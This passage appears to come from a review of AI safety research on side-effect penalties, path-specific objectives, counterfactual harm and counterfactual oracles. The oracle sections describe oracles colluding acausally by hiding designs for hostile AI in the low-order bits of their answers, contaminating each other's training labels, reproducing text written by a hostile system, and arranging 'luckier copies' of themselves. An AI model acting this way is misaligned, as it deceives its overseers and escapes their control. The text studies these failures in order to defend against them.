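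Overman and Bayati prove that if a large enough weight leads to safe behaviour, the long-run violation rate stays within the target, even when an adversary chooses the situations. In their experiments, weaker overseers constrained a deliberately misaligned stronger agent on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software tasks. The method also substantially reduced ethical violations on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of games, while preserving reward. Violation rates were close to the targets in both experiments.

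This guarantee is useful for frequent, visible and fairly minor violations. It offers little protection against a single catastrophe, because the weight rises only after the damage is done. If a violation goes undetected, the system treats the action as safe and lowers the weight.

### Leaving out effects on a user's opinions

A penalty for side effects gives the agent a reason to keep things close to the baseline. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead aims to give the agent no reason to influence certain things at all. It calls a part of the world delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A user's political opinions are an example.

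The agent's score includes only effects that do not pass through the delicate variables $Z$. To calculate it, the designer assumes that the agent takes action $a$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, but sets $Z$ to the values it would have had under a default action $\bar a$:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Suppose a recommender can show a user either useful posts or posts that provoke outrage. Useful posts get 5 clicks today and lead to 12 views tomorrow. Outrage posts get 4 clicks today and lead to 10 views tomorrow, but they make the user angrier, so the user clicks on 90% of tomorrow's posts instead of 50%. Under the default policy of showing random posts, the click rate would stay at 50%.

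| Posts today | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| useful | 5 + 12 × 0.5 = 11 | 5 + 12 × 0.5 = 11 |
| outrage | 4 + 10 × 0.9 = 13 | 4 + 10 × 0.5 = 9 |

An ordinary recommender shows outrage posts, while a path-specific one shows useful posts. No path leads from the path-specific recommender's decision through the user's opinions to its score, so it has no control incentive on those opinions. It still gets credit for bringing the user back, because the designer has not classed loyalty as delicate.

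The agent can still respond to delicate variables that change for other reasons. In a small test, an agent received a reward of 1 for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 for reaching it by a short path. A person blocked the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushed them in. The path-specific agent took the long path, because its score was calculated as if the person would stay where they were. But if the person was already in the river, for example because a random action by the agent had pushed them in, the path-specific agent took the short path.

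Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' news recommendation simulation, where population-based training had sped up changes in users' interests. They treated interests as delicate and loyalty as an ordinary variable. They tested three versions, which set interests to their initial values, to values from a simple rule for how interests develop, or to values from a simulation with random recommendations. In 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as fast as before.

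The interests still drifted, however, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, even when the recommendations are random. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues consider this plausible for political preferences, which withstand pressure from many sides, but they have no general way to prove it. The assumption would be false if the posts that best suited a user's current opinions also radicalised that user.

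Several earlier methods are special cases of this objective. Decoupled approval, rewards from a frozen model of the user's preferences, and optimisation with the current reward function all replace a delicate variable with a value that the agent's action can't affect, so they all depend on stability too.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Path-specific scores remove an incentive, but they don't measure whether an action left anybody worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing a person's actual outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action. If action $a$ in context $x$ led to outcome $y$, the harm is

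$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

where $y^*$ is a possible outcome under the default action $\bar a$, and $U$ is the person's own utility. The maximum prevents benefits to some people from cancelling out harm to others.

In one example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under treatment 1, half of the unaffected 40% recover anyway, so both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%.

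| Treatment | Recover | Recover, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have recovered untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

If survival is worth 1, the last column gives the expected harm, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises the recovery rate is indifferent between the two treatments. An agent that maximises $U - \lambda h$ with $\lambda = 1$ values treatment 1 at 0.8 and treatment 2 at 0.7.

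Subtracting extra points for deaths after treatment 2 would not always give the same result as using counterfactuals. In a different population, the two treatments' effects might be swapped, so that treatment 1 kills 20% of patients. Both recovery rates would still be 80%, so the agent's data would look the same as before and it would still choose treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a score factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. For any factual score, some change in how outcomes come about will make the score favour a needlessly harmful action, even after the agent retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another would be at least as good on average and do less harm. The theorem requires a default action and at least two others, none of which is better than another whatever the outcomes. It doesn't show that such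 changes are common. An agent that penalizes harm will avoid needlessly harmful actions only if its causal model is right about the new population.

They also applied the measure to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 mg a day. With a strong penalty for harm, the best dose was 17.3 mg. According to the model, a lower dose could avoid 90% of the harm while giving up only 2% of the benefit. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have fared without the drug.

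### Whether an action can harm someone who would have suffered anyway

The definition of harm depends heavily on the default action. By the usual standard, Alice hasn't harmed Bob if she doesn't give him her golf clubs. But if she is a shop assistant and he has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever applies the definition.

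The simple formula also gives a strange result if Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have. It counts the harm as zero because Bob would have lost them anyway. Richens and colleagues deal with this by leaving out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, much as a path-specific objective leaves out effects on opinions.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, treat such cases differently. They say an event harms someone if it causes that person's utility to fall below a default level. To test for causation, they ask what a different action would have led to, and they may hold other facts fixed at their actual values. If we hold fixed the fact that Eve did not steal the clubs, Bob would have kept them had Alice left them alone, so Alice's theft caused his loss. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), uses the same contrast between actions to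 measure how much harm occurred.

Beckers and colleagues apply their account to a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. Under Richens and colleagues' formula, with inaction as the default, the swerve does not harm Bob. Bob objects that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. Beckers and colleagues regard it as an advantage that their account can express disagreements about harm as disagreements about the default level.

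Richens and colleagues reply that holding facts fixed can blame the wrong person. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. This is a serious problem for an agent that has to avoid harm, although Richens and colleagues also have to decide case by case which effects to leave out.

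### What the data cannot show

A trial can't show directly whether a treatment killed somebody who would otherwise have lived, because each patient either gets it or doesn't. In the trial, 50% of patients recover without treatment and 80% recover with it. These rates are compatible with any harm from 0, if every treated patient who died would have died anyway, to 0.2, if they would all have recovered without treatment. Treatments at either extreme would produce the same rates, so no amount of such data could tell them apart. To do that, doctors need to know how the treatments work. The earlier dice game had the same problem, because the answer depended on whether the green die landed the same way in both worlds.

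Attainable utility preservation avoids this problem because it compares averages, and an agent can estimate the average result of each action by trying it. But a penalty that compares averages can't distinguish between the two treatments.

One cautious solution is to use the highest harm consistent with the data. Richens and colleagues point out that this guarantees at least the intended degree of caution. But it gives both treatments a harm of 0.2. With $\lambda = 2$, each is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 for no treatment, so the agent would withhold even the treatment that never harms anyone.

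Path-specific scores have a similar problem. To measure the score for outrage posts directly, the designer would need a user who has seen them but still has the opinions that random posts would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues note that without further assumptions, even experiments can't identify such effects more than one time step ahead. In a simulation, the designer can identify them by running it again with the same random events and a different action.

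Errors in estimating what would have happened otherwise matter less for path-specific scores than for harm. If the designer misjudges what the user's opinions would have been, the recommender may choose worse posts, but it still can't raise its score by changing the user's actual opinions, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on its action. An agent that underestimates the harm of treatment 2, however, may prescribe it.

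## When several oracles or later agents are involved

The proof that a counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing events covers a single oracle. *A note on misunderstanding the boundaries of models* gives safe oracle designs as an example of results that remain true within their model but fail when oracles can make deals with one another. Even without a deal, oracles can distort each other's training data, and a hostile AI system that arises later may write the text that people have asked an oracle to predict.

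### Separate random draws

Suppose one bank owns counterfactual oracle A, another owns counterfactual oracle B, and both ask about the company with an underlying strength of 6. Each bank uses its own random draw to hide 1% of its oracle's answers. The company earns 6 if neither bank sees a forecast. Otherwise it earns $4.2 + 0.6x$, where $x$ is the average of the forecasts the banks see.

A commenter on Dai's post pointed out what goes wrong. When the draw hides A's answer, the other bank can almost always still read B's, so B's forecast affects the profit that becomes A's training label. If B forecasts $x_B$, the best forecast for A is

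$$x_A = 0.99\,(4.2 + 0.6x_B) + 0.01 \times 6 = 4.218 + 0.594x_B$$

and the same holds for B with the letters swapped. If both start at 6 and keep adjusting to each other, their forecasts rise to 7.78, 8.84 and 9.47, and eventually settle at 10.39. That is nearly the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5. Neither bank broke the rule against asking a second oracle after an erasure. The second oracle simply belonged to somebody else.

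The commenter proposes a shared draw, which hides both answers or neither. The company then earns 6 in every training case, and both oracles learn to forecast 6. The banks could instead keep separate draws and train only on cases in which both answers were hidden, but they would then get one label per 10,000 questions instead of one per 100.

Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem with two AI companies whose oracles predict semiconductor prices. The problem remains even if each oracle predicts a world in which it does not exist. With two such oracles, each bases its forecast on a world where the other is alone and forecasts 6, so it forecasts 7.8, and every further oracle moves the forecasts closer to 10.5. Rubi and Johannes also consider an oracle that predicts what would happen if a simple program with fixed answers replaced it. Its users would still have an answer in the imagined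 world, so they would have less reason to look for another oracle. If the program always forecast a profit of 5, a lone oracle would forecast 7.2. But with several oracles, the program would have to replace all of them.

A shared draw is hard to organise because it has to cover every oracle whose forecasts affect the same outcome, including competitors' oracles, and hide their answers for the same period. Participants also have a motive to cheat. For example, a bank that secretly reads its forecast during a shared erasure gains information its rivals don't have.

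A designer can check for contamination by comparing cases where the draw hid only this oracle's answer with cases where the other oracles' answers were hidden too. In the example, the company's profit would average about 10.4 in the first group and 6 in the second. When each oracle has its own draw, the second group is tiny, so the designer would need competitors to agree to hide some answers at the same time to run the test.

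### Deals between oracles that never communicate

Oracles might also help each other on purpose. Fox's *Acausal Trade* describes agents that each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even though they can't communicate. The idea comes from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Under causal decision theory, a player considers only what its own choice causes, so it defects whatever the other player does. Superrational players know that they reason alike and will therefore choose alike, so they compare only mutual defection with mutual cooperation, and cooperate.

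Armstrong applied this to oracles in 2019, in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. In the paper's scenario, two counterfactual oracles each hide in their answers a design for a hostile AI that would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. The design can go in the least significant part of the answer, where it reduces accuracy only slightly. An oracle gains nothing when people read its own answer, but it can gain when its answer is hidden and people read the other oracle's.

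Some invented numbers show the incentive. Let each oracle have its own 1% draw. Normally an honest answer scores 0.9 after an erasure, and an answer containing a design scores 0.8. If people read the other oracle's design and build the hostile AI, it takes control of the quantity in question, so that an answer with a design scores 1 and an honest one scores 0. These are one oracle's expected scores in the cases that count, when its own answer is hidden:

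| This oracle's answer | Other oracle is honest | Other oracle includes a design |
|---|---|---|
| honest | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| includes a design | 0.8 | 0.998 |

Superrational oracles compare 0.9 with 0.998, and both include a design. Causal decision theory gives only partial protection. Two causal oracles can both stay honest, since honesty is each one's best reply to the other's honesty. But if one oracle can tell from the other's code that the other has committed to including a design, the first oracle's best reply is to include one too. So a developer who manages to build a causal oracle still has to worry about oracles built by other developers.

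Armstrong doesn't claim that superrational oracles would do this automatically. Whether they would depends on their decision theories, their incentives and the security around them. The example also assumes that each oracle can predict the other reliably, that a working design fits into the spare room in an answer, and that people would build what they found there.

Low-bandwidth oracles could each contribute a fragment of a design. If they answer one after another, even causal oracles can collude, because later oracles see the earlier fragments and every oracle earns its reward in the world where people read the answers. Causal oracles can't collude this way if they answer simultaneously and in isolation.

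A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that no bargaining was necessary. Suppose one oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself. If both forecasts encode the same hostile AI, that AI could make them correct by manipulating prices and harvests to match. This is a self-fulfilling prediction spread over two oracles, but the example gives no reason why they would arrive at it instead of an ordinary pair of forecasts.

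Copies of a single oracle raise the same issue. In one entry in the *Contest*, a person answered the question after an erasure, with help from the oracle on subquestions. Dai worried that the oracle might slant those answers to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Hiding the subquestion answers as well would prevent this, but people would have to do all the work themselves. With three subquestions per question and ten levels, there would be 59,049 questions at the bottom level alone. The entrant also tried subtracting the other copies' average loss from each copy's own, so that they couldn't all gain together. As the entrant noticed, the subtracted term doesn't depend on the copy's own answer, so it has no effect on gradient descent.

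### An oracle that rejects every deal

Armstrong's proposed repair modifies functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs, including inside other agents' predictions. The repaired oracle first supposes that its algorithm gives some default answer $a_\varnothing$, such as a blank, and works out how every other agent would respond. It then holds those responses fixed and picks the best answer:

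$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{algorithm gives } a_\varnothing,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{answer} = a)]$$

In the example, an oracle that leaves its answer blank cannot do the other oracle a favour, so the other oracle does best to be honest. The repaired oracle then compares 0.9 with 0.8 and is honest too.

This repair isn't stable, and Armstrong concedes most of the reasons. If another oracle will include a design no matter what, the repaired oracle still does best by including one too, so other oracles gain by appearing inflexible. To resist this, it would have to recognise that the inflexibility is faked, or that somebody built it into the other oracle to get this result. The repaired oracle also forgoes useful cooperation, even with copies of itself, so it would drop the rule if it could design a successor, and training might remove the rule for the same reason. Its forecasts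 can also be wrong, because it assumes that others are responding to a blank.

The rule also requires the oracle to know which oracle it is. If it is unsure, even causal reasoning leads it to look for the policy that would be best for all the systems it might be. Armstrong suggests instructing it to answer as the oracle in this box, at this time. One commenter objected that a distant superintelligence could simulate the oracle and give the simulation the same instruction. A designer would have to build in the assumption that no such simulation exists, and nobody has explained how to do that for a network trained on ordinary data.

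The first step has a further difficulty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed functional decision theory, don't explain how to calculate probabilities on the supposition that an algorithm gives an answer it doesn't actually give. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as the theory's main open question. Rubi and Johannes likewise know of no way to train an oracle that ignores both what its predictions cause and what they merely reveal about other agents.

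A shared draw looks like a better repair because it doesn't depend on the oracle's decision theory. If the draw always hides both answers together, nobody has read the other oracle's design when an oracle is scored. Two oracles that include designs then score 0.8 each, and two honest ones score 0.9. With these numbers, honesty still scores higher when the draws don't match perfectly, as long as the other answer is hidden in more than half of an oracle's erasures.

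For each pair of oracles, the designer should check whether people could read one oracle's answer when the other's score counts. If they could, the designer should assume the two can reward each other, whatever decision theory either is supposed to follow. Oracles outside the arrangement remain a danger, including any whose answers from before the draw are still in circulation.

### Texts written by a hostile system

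*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) called its two designs safe and useful. Dai thought this was wrong or misleading, partly because of the earlier worry that a hostile system might take control of the labels. That worry is most serious when the oracle predicts what people would have written, which was the use that did best in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. In one entry, the user promises that after an erasure they will spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message they can to their past self, and the oracle predicts that message. If a hostile AI takes over during the week, it can write the message instead, and the user will read a prediction of the AI's text.

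Erasure doesn't rule this out, because the author of the message can influence the reader without the oracle's answer affecting the message. The oracle doesn't need to make a deal or have any goal beyond accuracy.

The hostile system does need an unusual motive, because it exists in the world where an erasure occurred and the reader it hopes to influence exists in the world where none did. Dai notes that it must be willing to give up something in its own world to gain control of another. Decision theorists call this kind of problem counterfactual mugging. In the standard version, a coin lands tails and a reliable predictor asks someone for $100. Had it landed heads, the predictor would have paid that person $10,000, but only if it expected them to hand over the $100 after tails. A system that cares only about consequences in its own world would refuse to hand over the $100, and likewise wouldn't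 write the message. But this is weak protection, since a system that has already taken over needs almost no resources to write a few pages of text.

The danger also depends on how likely such a takeover is before the text is due, and on how the oracle turns its forecast into an answer. If the chance is 1%, an oracle that answers with a random sample from its forecast has a 1% chance of reproducing the hostile text. An oracle that gives the single most likely text could be far worse. Suppose people might write any of a million texts with equal probability, while the hostile system would always write the same one. The hostile text is then about 10,000 times as likely as any human one, so the oracle would give that text as its answer.

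One participant in the *Contest* concluded that nobody should use oracles with long answers. Dai thought this was too strong, because with some probabilities they might still be the best option. Shorter forecasts greatly reduce the risk. If the risk is 1% a year, a text due tomorrow has about a 0.003% chance of coming from a hostile system, and someone who asks for one every day for a year runs a total risk of about 1%. If each text were instead due a year after it was requested, and the oracle sampled each one independently, the chance of at least one hostile text would be 97%.

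Short answers also help. Suppose Alice wants to know whether a line of research will pay off within a month, and the software reports only whether the probability exceeds 20%. A hostile system with a 1% chance of arising can change the answer only if the probability would otherwise be between about 19.2% and 20.2%. But in the worst case, each such answer could double the chance of a takeover, so the risk can grow over many questions. An oracle that picks from a list of actions may also avoid the one that would stop a hostile system, if that system would give the oracle the highest reward.

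Longer chains are possible when forecasts overlap. An oracle may predict a text by people who have read a later oracle's answer, which may in turn contain text from later still. The participant who raised this problem came to accept a rule for oracles that forecast $N$ days ahead. When an erasure hides such an oracle's answer, its users stop consulting oracles for $N$ days, and insurance pays for the inconvenience. No text from beyond the $N$ days can then reach the reader. However, this works only if other people's oracles stop too, so the rule amounts to a shared draw followed by a pause.

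Before asking for a text, a designer should therefore list everyone and everything that could have written it by the due date, and estimate the chance that the author is hostile. A measurement or a machine-checked proof gives an intruder less room to insert a message than an essay does, though a proof can still hide one in unnecessary steps. The scoring program can also replace the text with a fixed error message if a security alarm goes off before the due date. The oracle then has no incentive to reproduce what an intruder wrote, unless the intruder avoided setting off the alarm.

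### Luckier copies

An oracle that cares only about its current answer might still have a use for copies of itself. In the comments on Dai's post, Ofer imagined an oracle that causes many "luckier" copies to run, each almost certain to get a perfect score, for example because the right answer is already stored in its memory. Suppose the original expects a loss of 0.2 and arranges for 99 copies with a loss of zero. If it can't tell which of the 100 it is and considers each equally likely, its expected loss falls to 0.002. The loss falls because the oracle is now more likely to be one of the copies, even though it doesn't value their success.

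Christiano replied that ordinary training penalises this behaviour if it shows up in training cases, because it makes the current answer less accurate. Ofer agreed, but training might still produce such an oracle without ever giving it a chance to act this way. The same problem arises with learned optimisers that care about later episodes. A designer can test for it by asking the oracle the same question while varying what it is told about how many copies are running and how reliable their hardware is. If these facts are irrelevant to the quantity being asked about, the answer shouldn't change.
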